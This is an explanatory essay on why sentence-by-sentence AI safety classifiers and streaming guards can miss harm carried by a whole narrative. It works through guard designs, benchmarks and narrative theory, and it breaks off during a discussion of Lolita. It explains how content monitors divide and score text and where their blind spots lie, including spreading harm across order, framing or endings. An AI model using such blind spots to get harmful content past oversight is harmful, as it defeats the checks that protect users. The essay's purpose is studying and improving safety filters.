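# Why sentence-by-sentence safety checks can miss harm carried by a whole narrative

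## How safety filters divide a text, and what they might miss

A safety filter is a program that checks what people type into an AI system, or what the system produces, and decides whether to let it through. It relies on a safety classifier, a model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Many filters check a long text in pieces, such as single words, sentences or messages, and treat the whole as unsafe if any piece is. This works when the harm is in one place, as in a line of bomb-making instructions. It may fail when the harm depends on how the pieces fit together, for example through the order in which a story tells its events, the narrator's attitude, the ending, or a suggestion that builds up over hundreds of pages. Some designers think good checks on small pieces catch nearly everything that matters. Others would have a judge read the finished work, and others still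 would keep a running record of earlier material to consult as the text is checked.

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, describes a classifier that gives each item a yes-or-no flag and, for each of thirteen categories of harm, a score between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence. The guide's example is a single frame from a war film, which scores about 0.86 for violence and so gets a flag. The classifier received only that frame, so the score can't reflect whether the film glorifies or condemns the war. OpenAI tells developers to treat such scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

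### Units of judgement and the worst-piece rule

A safety filter's unit of judgement is the stretch of text or action it gives a verdict on. The smallest common unit is the token, the word or part of a word that a language model writes at each step. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of a classifier, one that labels the complete response and one that labels each token as the model produces it. Sentences, messages and fixed-length chunks fall in between. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the unit can be a single step (OpenAI's classifier covers the arguments an agent passes to a tool) or the whole trajectory of actions and results.

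Filters check text in small units mostly for speed. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, and Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that a check on the finished answer may come after the user has read the dangerous part. A streaming guard is a classifier that judges output while the model is still writing and can stop it.

Many pieces yield many verdicts, and the filter needs one. The aggregation rule turns the verdicts on pieces into a verdict on the whole, and the usual rule takes the worst piece:

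$$S = \max_i \; g(w_i)$$

Here $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ are the windows, the stretches of text the classifier processes one at a time, and $g$ scores each window. The filter flags the text if $S$ reaches a set threshold. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, scores a half-written answer this way, using the highest unsafe probability of any token in it and a threshold of 0.8. RubyLLM, a programming library, does the same with a batch of separate items. It flags the batch if any item is flagged, and keeps the highest score in each category.

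Using the maximum score stops someone from burying one lethal paragraph in forty pages of recipes, which an average would allow. But every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a hundred, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless stories that are fifty sentences long ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the tendency shows up in practice. On one of their two benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found that their own detector and a rival both made most of their false alarms in the longest fifth of the responses. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard makes a small correction for stray errors by flagging a response only when two tokens in a row look bad.

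Changing the aggregation rule alone can make some slow build-up visible, provided each piece scores a little above zero. For example, the detector of Garg and colleagues gives each token a small hazard $q_i$ and accumulates the hazards into a running risk, $R_t = 1 - \prod_{i \le t}(1 - q_i)$, which can rise but never fall. A hundred tokens with a hazard of 0.01 each bring the risk to 63%, whereas the maximum of those hundred hazards is 0.01.

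### Two meanings of "local"

The phrase "sentence by sentence" runs together two designs that fail in different ways.

A local classifier, in the strict sense, sees only the piece of text it is checking. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the manual for a widely available filtering tool, describes a default window of 200 new tokens plus 50 carried over from the previous chunk. Each check ignores anything earlier, and the stream ends if any check blocks a chunk. NVIDIA warns developers that smaller chunks risk missing violations that cross from one chunk to the next. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which looks for attempts to hijack a model rather than for harmful content as such, has a window of 512 tokens. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel, which means the content of one segment can't affect the result for another.

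In the other design, the guard gives a verdict at every sentence or token, but it first reads everything up to that point (the prefix), so it lacks only the text still to come. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that shows the user each new sentence only after judging the user's question together with the whole answer so far. The token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard also reads the earlier text.

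Let $p_i$ be the prefix that ends with sentence $i$. A prefix-reading guard computes the maximum of $g(p_1), \dots, g(p_n)$, where $p_n$ is the entire text. If $g$ scores complete works accurately, the guard will therefore catch everything that a check of the complete work would catch. But it may do so only at $p_n$, when the user has already read all but the last sentence. It may also fire too early, at a passage that the ending would have made acceptable. A local classifier can't detect harm if no window contains the evidence, however much $g$ improves.

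A safety filter can compensate for a missing ending by guessing it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate, from a partial answer, how harmful the likely continuations are. The Qwen team uses a related idea to make training data. To find where a response becomes unsafe, it has several language models continue the response from each token, and looks for the first token after which at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or doubtful. A separate model must also classify the text up to that token as unsafe, without looking ahead. The team then labels every token from there on as unsafe. This method is sensible for instructions and insults, but it assumes that an unsafe text has a point where the harm begins. A story whose harm depends on its last line may not have such a point until it is over.

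### The tablets story

In this example, a man with heart trouble stops taking his tablets, walks every morning and feels better. The story then ends in one of two ways. The scores in the table are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Martin had taken heart tablets for nine years. | 0.02 |
| In March he stopped taking them. | 0.12 |
| Every morning he walked to the harbour and back. | 0.01 |
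| By June he felt better than he had in years. | 0.01 |
| *Ending A:* His doctor read the new results and admitted that she had been wrong. | 0.03 |
| *Ending B:* In July he collapsed on the harbour steps, and that night he went back on the tablets. | 0.20 |

Both versions pass the filter, with the highest-scoring piece at 0.12 for ending A and 0.20 for ending B. Version A presents stopping treatment as a cure for a bad heart and the doctors who object as mistaken, while version B warns against doing what Martin did. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would not help, because the filter would then block the warning and still pass the dangerous version. Version B scores higher because a man collapsing on some steps resembles the content classifiers are meant to detect (OpenAI's violence category includes physical injury), while the doctor's apology in version A does not.

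A fair comparison between judging pieces of a text and judging the whole has to use the same list of forbidden content for both. OpenAI's thirteen categories include none for bad medical advice, so a filter using them would pass version A even if it checked the complete story, and the size of the unit would make no difference. The category list in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* does include "Specialized Advice", which fits such a story. Length also affects the comparison. Five sentences fit within one of NVIDIA's 200-token chunks, so a classifier with that window would check the whole story at once. A 3,000-word version, about 4,000 tokens, would fill some twenty chunks, with the abandoned tablets in one of the first and the doctor's admission in the last.

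### Where the harm can come from

The same story, varied a little, shows four ways in which a text can carry more than its sentences do.

Plot order is the sequence in which a text tells its events, and readers infer causes from it. "He stopped the tablets. He felt better." suggests that stopping helped. "He felt better. He stopped the tablets." suggests that he stopped because he thought he was well. Both versions contain the same sentences, so a filter that scores each sentence separately and takes the highest score returns the same $S$ for both. Propagandists used plot order long before filters existed. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two pictures from a German children's book of 1936. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each picture alone is a fairly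 ordinary scene, but together they make an antisemitic accusation that would disappear if their order were reversed.

Framing is the viewpoint and attitude through which a text presents its events. If version A began with "My uncle, who also believes the moon landings were filmed in Spain, tells it like this," the later sentences would stay the same, but the reader would have a reason to doubt all of them, including the doctor's admission.

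Resolution covers how a story ends and what the ending implies about the conduct shown before it. The versions with endings A and B differ only in resolution. One ending makes the conduct in their four shared sentences look like a success, and the other makes it look like a mistake.

Accumulation is harm that grows through repetition or through the combination of many small parts. One story about a man who did well without his tablets is an anecdote, but a chatbot that tells an anxious patient a new one every evening for three months, each with a different illness and the same moral, could persuade the patient to stop treatment. Parts can also combine within a single novel, if one chapter names a drug, another describes how fast a character cut the dose, and a third describes how he hid this from the clinic. A reader could then piece together a set of instructions that no single chapter contains.

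### A test for harm of the whole

These cases suggest a working test. A text is harmful as a whole if every piece passes when judged alone, and if changing only the order, frame or ending changes the verdict on the full text. Version A meets both conditions because each sentence passes and a new last line turns it into a warning.

Recent research on images and video has examined cases close to the first condition. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies videos in which every component is harmless by itself but some combination of two or more is harmful. One group of people watched complete videos, another watched the same videos as isolated parts in shuffled order, and both were asked whether they saw anything harmful. When the harm was spread over successive scenes, viewers of the whole said yes 96.25% of the time, compared with 2.50% for viewers of the parts.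 For harmless videos on similar themes, the figures were 3.13% and 2.50%. The study shows that people can regularly judge a whole video harmful and its parts harmless. It doesn't show how common such videos are, because most of the harmful videos came from a pipeline designed to produce this effect, and human checkers had removed the failures.

Their definition is looser than the working test in one respect, because two components out of twenty are enough to satisfy it. A filter with a slightly wider window might catch such a pair without processing the rest. What counts as "harm of the whole" always depends on the size of the pieces being checked, so any claim that filters miss it should specify that size.

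The second condition guards against a different error. A judge might condemn version A only out of dislike for stories about people who stop their medicine. That judge would condemn version B too, so only a matched twin can expose the error. Leng and colleagues wrote such twins for their picture stories, with the same number of panels and much the same surface content but without the hateful point. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which studies harmless questions that become harmful next to a particular picture, takes the same precaution in training. It pairs each picture once with a question the model should refuse and once with a question it should answer, so that the model learns to refuse the combination and not the picture. When harm comes from accumulation, the twin has to differ in the number of repetitions or parts, because the order, frame and ending may all stay the same.

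### How researchers score a detector

This research often uses three measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. AUC-ROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Leng and colleagues tested a monitor that reads all of a user's requests so far, one of several they built, and it reached 97.3% recall at a false-positive rate of 1.82%. Those results are strong on a test set where about half the items are hateful. On a service where one session in a thousand is hateful, the same rates would produce 97 correct flags and about 1,800 false alarms per 100,000 sessions. Yu and colleagues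 count false positives more strictly for streaming guards. They record one if the guard flags a harmless response at any prefix, even if it would have cleared the finished text.

AUC-ROC is the most informative of the three metrics for matched stories because it does not depend on the detector's threshold. In the tablets example, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one. A detector that did this for every such pair would have an AUC-ROC below 50%.

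## The case that checking small pieces is enough

The designers of streaming guards could accept everything about the tablets story and still regard it as a rare case. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, states the main premise, that a harmful response usually contains the evidence of its own harm. Instructions for a weapon have to name the parts, and a threat has to contain threatening language. On this view, a filter only has to recognise evidence that is already on the page, and doesn't need to interpret the text as a critic would.

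A filter also has to act before the reader sees the harm, because a system can't take back what it has already shown, as Yu and colleagues point out.

Checking small pieces also makes a decision easier to dispute. If a filter flags one sentence, the user can reply that it is a quotation or a joke, and a human reviewer can check the complaint in seconds. A verdict on a 3,000-word story is much less specific, so it is harder to contest and review. In *Graphically Speaking*, a study of abusive comments on Reddit, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) argue that users should keep the right to appeal against automatic moderation. That right is more useful when the user knows which sentence triggered the block.

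The three guards below best represent this view, though they are not strictly local classifiers. Each one gives a verdict at every token or sentence, based on the user's request and the whole answer so far. This approach depends on harm becoming detectable in the text early enough for the guard to stop it.

### A guard that counts harmful words

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as a chatbot produces it. Li and colleagues trained it on FineHarm, their own set of about 29,000 prompts with answers. Some of the answers came from an existing safety dataset. An uncensored model wrote the rest, and three moderation services voted on whether each of those was harmful. A language model then labelled every sentence. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and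 a benign answer only if it had none. Within the harmful sentences, they marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and ignored words such as "of" and "and". They adopted this crude rule after two subtler methods produced labels they found unreasonable.

During training the model learns to score every token and also, with a second scorer, the complete answer. An extra penalty applies when the two disagree:

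$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}} \cdot \max_i c_i\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the harm score of token $i$ and $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the score of the complete answer. If the complete answer scores 0.9 and its worst token only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If the worst token also scores 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. The worst-piece rule is therefore part of the training. To reduce the penalty, a model that gives an answer a high harm score has to give at least one token a high score too, or lower its score for the answer. The last token's score could in principle reflect the harm of a whole story, because the scorer has processed everything before it. But to learn this, the model would need examples in which an innocuous last sentence is labeled harmful.

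In use, the monitor runs without the second scorer and stops an answer once a set number of tokens (four in the main tests) have scored above a threshold. Li and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for benign ones. The version with 1.5 billion parameters reached a macro F1 of 97.9%, against 98.2% for the same base model trained to judge finished answers. Without the penalty for disagreement, its score fell to 92.5%. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer's tokens. The largest version beat its full-response counterpart by nearly five points, but that counterpart did worse than much smaller full-response models, so a weak baseline probably explains the gap.

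### A guard that judges at each sentence

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, which releases each sentence only after checking it, on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For each unsafe answer, the annotation marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. A partial answer that stops before that sentence counts as safe. One that ends at that sentence or shortly after it counts as unsafe, as does the complete answer. Training started with complete conversations and then mixed in partial ones. SentGuard outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by a risk level and a category of harm. The streaming tests counted "uncertain" as unsafe.

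The checks add almost no delay. Each takes 36 milliseconds and runs while the chatbot is writing the next piece, so at ordinary speeds the reader waits only for the last check. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and interrupted 7.4% of safe ones. When it judged finished answers, its average F1 was 88.7%, about the same as the best full-response guard in the comparison (88.5%). Training on partial conversations as well as complete ones raised the share of unsafe answers it caught at the first sentence from 54% to 83% on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark.

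However, these "sentences" are very short. The software also cuts at commas, and the average piece is about ten tokens long, roughly enough for "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to". At that stage the guard can hardly have found any stated harm. More likely, it has detected that the chatbot is starting to comply with a harmful request, since the request is also in its input. That is useful, but it is weaker support than it seems for the claim that harmful text contains its own evidence.

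SentGuard's training scheme can represent a story that turns harmful in its last line, because the complete answer is always among the unsafe examples. But even if SentGuard learned to detect such stories perfectly, it would hold back only the doctor's apology in the tablets story.

### A guard that forecasts the rest

StreamGuard, the forecasting guard described in *Predict, Don't React*, has a different training target. For a request $x$ and a partial answer $y_{\le t}$, the method samples $M$ continuations $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$, has a judge score each completed answer between 0 and 1, and averages the scores:

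$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} O\left(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

The judge $O$ is a version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers, and $\Vert$ joins the partial answer to its continuation. Four language models each supply four continuations, so $M$ is 16. StreamGuard learns to predict $\hat{v}_t$ from the partial answer alone, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when in use. At the end of the answer, the target is the label of the finished text. The training examples come from four public safety datasets.

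A forecast works better for the tablets story than a search for a harmful word. After "By June he felt better than he had in years", half of the sampled continuations might prove Martin right and half might end with him in hospital. If the judge marked the first kind as harmful and passed the second, the target would be 0.5, which fairly describes the risk at that point. But the forecast depends on a judge that can interpret whole texts. If the judge passes every version of the story, the forecaster will learn to rate them all as safe.

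StreamGuard's largest version reached an average F1 of 81.9% on six sets of chatbot answers. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 80.4%, and the strongest full-response guard in the comparison scored 83.6%, so reading the finished answer still had a small advantage. Of 813 unsafe answers with a marked unsafe sentence, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of that sentence and never flagged 4.9%. Training on the worst of the sampled continuations, instead of their average, raised the share flagged by the end of the marked sentence to 95.1%, but it also raised the false-positive rate on deliberately tricky benign answers from 4.5% to 6.8%.

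Checking every token can take even less computation. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a small classifier to the chatbot's hidden states, the internal numbers used to generate its next word. The classifier adds less than a millisecond per token. On two sets of chatbot answers it averaged an F1 of 84.3%, against 84.1% for the best separate guard. The test of its token-by-token verdicts was much smaller, at 30 conversations, and the annotators marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe.

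### Whether a guard needs to reason

If the evidence of harm is explicit, a guard shouldn't have to reason before giving a verdict. Some recent guards write out a chain of reasoning first, which is also the obvious way to work out what an ending implies. Na built ResponseGuard to test whether this reasoning helps. ResponseGuard turns the request, the answer and any image into a single numerical summary, then computes a probability of harm from it in one pass. Na trained it on the same 123,000 examples used for a somewhat larger reasoning guard, with the reasoning removed.

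On a standard set of harmful-response tests, ResponseGuard averaged an F1 of 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for the reasoning guard. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took about ten seconds. The reasoning guard was better at judging users' requests (78.7% compared with 75.9%), mainly because of requests that came as images.

Na also had the reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning five times for the same input. The verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases, from which Na infers that the guard's verdict may be fixed before it writes the reasoning. The inference is weak because a guard that depends on its reasoning could also reach the same verdict each time, just as someone who adds up a column of figures five times will nearly always get the same total. The head-to-head comparison, with a gap of under one point, is better evidence that reasoning adds little on these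 benchmarks, although Na acknowledges that the two guards differ in base model and training objective. That could be because most harmful answers are easy to recognise, or because the benchmarks consist mostly of easy ones.

In streaming use, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way in. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers, at a threshold that Na chose to catch harm early.

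Results like these are hard to reconcile with the promise that a user can understand and contest a block. ResponseGuard returns only a probability, and Na suggests a separate explanation step for services that have to justify their decisions. SentGuard, by contrast, names a category of harm. The Streaming Content Monitor can show which words it counted, but Li and colleagues note that it also reacts to words such as "However". In one example, that word came just before a chatbot turned from condemning poaching to explaining how to do it. The earlier a guard stops an answer, the less text the user has to support a challenge. A user whose answer was cut off after ten tokens can't show that the rest would have been harmless.

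### What earlier research found about context

Research on abusive comments written by people gave some early support to the view that checking small pieces is enough. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues showed 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of raters. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were labelled toxic only with the context, and four only without it. The researchers then trained several classifiers on 20,000 comments and found no consistent gain from adding the previous comment.

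The 5.2% figure understates how much context mattered, because nearly all of the comments were harmless either way. Raters who saw the context called 16 comments toxic, and raters who didn't see it missed nine of them. These numbers are tiny, but they show how a small share of all labels can be a large share of the harmful ones.

Two larger studies followed in 2021. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, collected ratings of 10,000 online comments with and without the previous post, and 94.7% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same. Adding the previous post reduced the errors of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, on comments where context had changed the raters' minds, but these were so rare that the benefit disappeared over the full set. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual,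 What about NLP?*, gave raters the whole preceding thread for 8,018 tweets, and the share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%. The thread helped raters judge the tone of the conversation and made them less likely to call a tweet abusive when it contained swearing. On these tweets, a filter that reads single messages would mostly err by flagging too much.

Later tests of classifiers gave conflicting results on whether context helps. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), which covers abuse in conversations with chatbots, two simple classifiers got worse as they received more of the conversation. *Context Matters* (2025) reports that four classifiers improved substantially on Twitter replies when they could use features of the tweet being answered.

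A Reddit study by Nouri and colleagues helps explain the conflict. Annotators said context was crucial for about a third of the abusive comments. A classifier that read only the comment had an F1 of 74.5%. Pasting in the earlier comments did not help (74.2%), but a model that represented who was replying to whom reached 76.2%. So the 2020 result doesn't hold in general. Whether context helps depends on how common context-dependent abuse is in the data and on how the classifier receives the context.

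The gains are still modest. On the comments for which context was crucial, the classifier without context was right 70.7% of the time, and the best model 74.1%. Defenders of checking small pieces can fairly point out that even context-dependent abuse often leaves clues in the comment itself. But these classifiers were small by current standards, and a modern language model may make better use of a thread. All of these studies also used "context" to mean earlier messages, and none tested whether the way a text ends changes the verdict on what came before.

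### What the benchmarks contain

The main objection to the case for checking small pieces is that its evidence comes from short answers to openly harmful requests. The table shows the approximate length of an unsafe answer in the five benchmarks Yu and colleagues used, calculated from the number of tokens SentGuard saved by stopping early. It also shows how many unsafe answers SentGuard flagged at the first piece, which is about ten tokens long.

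| Benchmark | Length of an unsafe answer | Flagged at the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 90 tokens | 76% |
| Safe-RLHF | 110 tokens | 96% |
| StreamSafe | 180 tokens | 55% |
| XSTest | 270 tokens | 90% |
| WildGuardTest | 470 tokens | 83% |

A typical unsafe answer in the first three would fit inside one of NVIDIA's 200-token chunks, so judging a piece is hardly different from judging the whole answer. StreamGuard's timing test has a similar limitation because, according to *Predict, Don't React*, the marked unsafe sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers.

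FineHarm's harmful answers are longer, averaging about 416 words and 21 sentences. But 98.8% of them respond to a harmful prompt, and 46% of their sentences are labeled harmful. The monitor can therefore catch an average harmful answer by flagging any of nine or ten sentences, while an answer that is harmful only as a whole would have no such sentences to flag.

Li and colleagues' data filtering matters even more. They started with 14,064 harmful answers and ended with 12,837. If their rule about matching labels accounts for the whole drop, it removed about 9% of the harmful answers because the labelling model found no harmful sentence in them. Some of those were surely labelling errors, but the rule would also have removed any answer that was harmful only as a whole. The benign answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245, so up to 45% may have been removed because the model found a harmful sentence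 in an answer that was harmless overall, as might happen with a crime story. The test set comes from the remaining answers, so the macro F1 of 98% measures performance on answers where the sentence labels and the overall label already agree.

Defenders can reply that benchmarks full of stated harm may reflect what chatbots produce. Suppose that ten in every thousand harmful outputs are harmful only as a whole, and that a streaming guard misses 5% of the others, about the rate at which StreamGuard missed unsafe answers in its timing test. The guard would then miss about 50 outputs with stated harm, five times the number it could never catch because their harm lies in the whole. A company with a limited budget would do better to improve the ordinary guard. Xenos and colleagues' finding that 94.7% of labels stay the same without context also supports this view, although it concerns short comments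 by people.

The proportion in that example is invented, and these benchmarks can't be used to estimate the real one because neither is a sample of ordinary use. Much of FineHarm comes from prompts that researchers collected or wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour, and StreamSafe combines simulated harmful requests with conversations from a public safety dataset. The proportion would also change once people knew how a filter worked, because anyone trying to evade one that detects stated harm has a reason to leave the harm unstated.

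Even a sample of real traffic would give the wrong answer if people labeled it in small pieces. In the Wikipedia study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, raters who saw each comment alone would have reported 11 toxic comments and could not have known they had missed nine others. For a fair count, people would need to read complete answers first, decide whether each one is harmful, and only then look for a sentence that is harmful by itself.

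## The case that a story must be judged as a whole

Literary critics finish a work before they interpret any one line of it, and a fair count of harmful answers would require reading in the same order. In *Story and Discourse*, Chatman (1978) describes a familiar problem in elementary literature classes, where students understand every sentence of a story and still can't make sense of the whole. His field, narratology, studies how narratives work and tries to describe what those students are missing. Narratologists developed their terms for novels and films, but the same terms describe fairly exactly the harms a sentence filter could overlook.

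### Story and discourse

Chatman separates a narrative's story, meaning its events, characters and settings, from its discourse, the way an author or film-maker presents them. One story can yield many plots, because an author can change the order of telling, dwell on some events and leave others for the audience to guess. Researchers working on story-writing language models still use this distinction, though they often call the story *fabula*, the Russian term, as Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) explain in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*.

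The order of telling matters because readers infer cause from sequence. The novelist E. M. Forster called "The king died and then the queen died" a chronicle, and considered it a plot once "of grief" was added. Chatman thinks the two versions differ only in how explicit they are. Readers of the first will tend to assume that the king's death had something to do with the queen's, unless they have reason not to. They make such links using general beliefs so widely shared that authors rarely state them. In the tablets story, the belief might be that when someone feels better after a change, the change was responsible. A filter can't find that belief in the text, because the reader supplies it.

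A six-word story by Margaret Atwood, which Klauk, Köppe and Onea (2016) discuss in *More on narrative closure*, shows how little text an implied accusation needs: "Corpse parts missing. Doctor buys yacht." Neither sentence connects the doctor with a crime, but together they imply that the doctor sold the body parts. If the sentences were reversed, the yacht would look more like a motive, because the doctor would now need money. The distinction between story (what happens) and discourse (how it is told) therefore helps describe how an author can arrange sentences to convey a false causal claim, or an accusation against a person or group, and then deny having made it.

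Even the importance of an event can depend on what comes later. Chatman calls an event a kernel if removing it would break the logic of the plot. James Joyce's "Eveline" opens with a young woman sitting at a window, and Chatman admits that he could identify this as the start of a decision only after finishing the story. In another story, sitting at a window might just pass the time. This is a problem for datasets that label harm sentence by sentence. An annotator who stops at "In March he stopped taking them" doesn't yet know whether stopping will lead to a cure or a disaster.

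### Viewpoint, implied author and unreliable narrator

"Point of view" can mean whose perspective orients a narrative or who is speaking. Genette (1980) insists on separating the two in *Narrative Discourse* and calls the first focalization. A narrator who stands outside the events can still confine the account to what one character perceives and thinks, as in "The doctor had never once listened to him." The narrator speaks that sentence, but the complaint may be that of Martin, the patient. A classifier given only this sentence can't tell whether the text presents the doctor as careless or reports what a frightened patient believes.

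Focalization also affects which characters readers sympathize with. Booth (1961), in *The Rhetoric of Fiction*, points out that no author can be fair to everyone, since a play about Hamlet can't do justice to Claudius. He worried most about stories that stay inside one character's mind for long stretches. Literariness' *Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth* (2017) lists three things he said can interfere with readers' distance from a narrator: too little warning of irony, norms that are too complex or private to infer, and vivid psychological realism. The last of these can create sympathy for characters who don't deserve it. A story that stays with a violent man for two hundred pages could therefore make his grievances feel reasonable without any sentence praising violence.

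When a story approves of such a man, Booth attributes the approval to the implied author, the picture of the author that a reader forms from one particular work. He doesn't attribute it to the narrator, because authors invent narrators they disagree with, or to the real author, because one person can write books with very different values. Henry Fielding's *Jonathan Wild* suggests a man absorbed in public affairs and the damage done by ambition, while his *Amelia* opens in a tone of solemn moralising. Booth writes that the implied author's chief value is the one "expressed by the total form". Chatman adds that the implied author has no voice and can communicate only through the design of the whole work.

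An unreliable narrator is one whose values or account of events conflict with those of the implied author. Readers detect the conflict by comparing the narrator's words with the rest of the work. In Alfred Hitchcock's film *Stage Fright*, a man tells a friend how he became involved in a murder, and the audience watches his account as a flashback. The account is false, but nothing in the flashback reveals that.

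These concepts apply whether a story's framing makes a passage more or less harmful than it seems on its own. A bigot's monologue may belong to a novel that exposes him, and a calm, likeable narrator may lead readers to approve of cruelty. A local classifier can judge the tone of a speech, but the implied author's view of the speaker may depend on events chapters later.

### What an ending settles

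Closure is the sense that a story has ended and hasn't merely stopped. In *Narrative Closure*, Noël Carroll (2007) argues that readers feel closure when a narrative has answered all the questions it made salient. Some of these questions concern a single scene. Others, which he calls presiding macro-questions, hold the reader's attention through most or all of the text. In the tablets story, the presiding question is whether Martin was right to stop. The doctor's apology implies that he was, while Martin's collapse implies that he wasn't.

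In terms of closure, a harm of resolution can be described as a bad answer to a question that the author has taught the reader to care about. The answer doesn't need to look like advice, and it can appear in a sentence about test results. It can also imply a judgement without making any causal claim. Klauk and colleagues discuss Aristotle's example of a statue of a murdered man named Mitys, which falls on his murderer and kills him. The murder didn't cause the statue to fall, yet the death feels like a fitting end. An author could use the same device to suggest that victims deserve what happens to them, for instance by having every woman in a novel who leaves her husband die in an accident.

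A story's ending sometimes changes which question matters. After "Corpse parts missing", a reader wonders where the parts are. From the ending, "Doctor buys yacht", the reader instead learns who took them. Klauk and colleagues conclude that whether a story has closure can depend on whether one describes its plot during the reading or afterwards. A guard that checks a story sentence by sentence might correctly track a question that turns out not to matter.

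A story can also convey a message by leaving a question unanswered. Carroll mentions art films of the 1960s that avoid closure to suggest that existence has no meaning. Readers may supply an ending themselves, and Klauk and colleagues cite the critic Viktor Shklovsky's remark that a closing line about the weather can be enough to make them do so. If the tablets story stopped in June with the sun on the harbour, many readers would probably conclude that Martin was cured.

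### How often a text tells an event

Genette uses the term "frequency" for the relation between how often something happens in the story and how often the text tells it. In *Literary Review*, David Lodge gives an example of each of the four possibilities.

| What happens | How the text tells it | Lodge's example |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Once | Moll Flanders' first theft |
| Once | Many times | Lord Jim's leap into the lifeboat |
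| Many times | Many times | The lovers' meetings in *Lady Chatterley's Lover* |
| Many times | Once | "It rained every day that week" |

Retelling a rare event many times can make it seem common. If a novel describes a single assault by a migrant through the eyes of six witnesses, a reader may come to feel that there were six assaults. The worst-piece rule would miss the repetition. In the opposite technique, which Genette calls iterative narration, one sentence describes many events as a habit. "Whenever he skipped a dose, he slept better" makes a general claim, and a local classifier has a fair chance of catching it. Genette also found a hybrid in Marcel Proust's novels, where the narrator presents long, very specific conversations as if they happened every Sunday. A propagandist could use this hybrid to make one vivid incident seem routine.

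Frequency is only part of accumulation. It describes repetition within a narrative, but it is of little use for judging a novel whose chapters together contain a set of instructions. It also applies only to a finished work. A chatbot that tells a patient a new story every evening never produces one, so a critic who wants to judge the whole would first have to decide where it begins and ends.

### Depicting conduct and inviting approval of it

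Many novels depict murder, but few endorse it. Philosophers of art explain the difference by separating what a work depicts from the attitude it invites its audience to take. In *The Ethical Criticism of Art*, Berys Gaut uses this distinction to defend ethicism, the thesis that a work is aesthetically worse to the extent that it manifests reprehensible attitudes. By this standard, a novel narrated by a torturer is flawed if it presents the torture as something to enjoy, but not merely because it contains torture.

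Gaut's argument for this is based on what he calls prescribed responses. A thriller presents certain events as frightening, and a tragedy presents others as pitiable. If the prescribed response would be unethical, the audience has a reason to withhold it, and the work fails to achieve one of its aims. *Fatal Prescription*, a paper about this argument, quotes his example of a comedy that presents heartless cruelty as funny, which Gaut thinks makes its humour flawed. Carroll reached the similar but weaker conclusion that the moral features of a narrative are at least sometimes aesthetic features too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* calls this view moderate moralism. *In Defence of the Ethical Evaluation of Narrative Art* reports that his version of the argument appeals to how morally sensitive audiences respond.

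Both men were arguing about artistic value, and only their first step, the distinction between depicting and inviting, carries over to safety. A cruel comedy fails as comedy when the audience refuses to laugh, but for safety that refusal is the good outcome, and the danger is that the audience laughs. A filter can therefore use the distinction whether or not immoral art is bad art.

### The case of *Lolita*

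Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955) is a hard test for the distinction. Its narrator, Humbert Humbert, is an educated, witty man who abuses his young stepdaughter and describes the abuse as a great love. Towards the end he condemns himself for taking away her childhood. Critics agree on what the novel depicts but have argued for decades about the attitude it invites.

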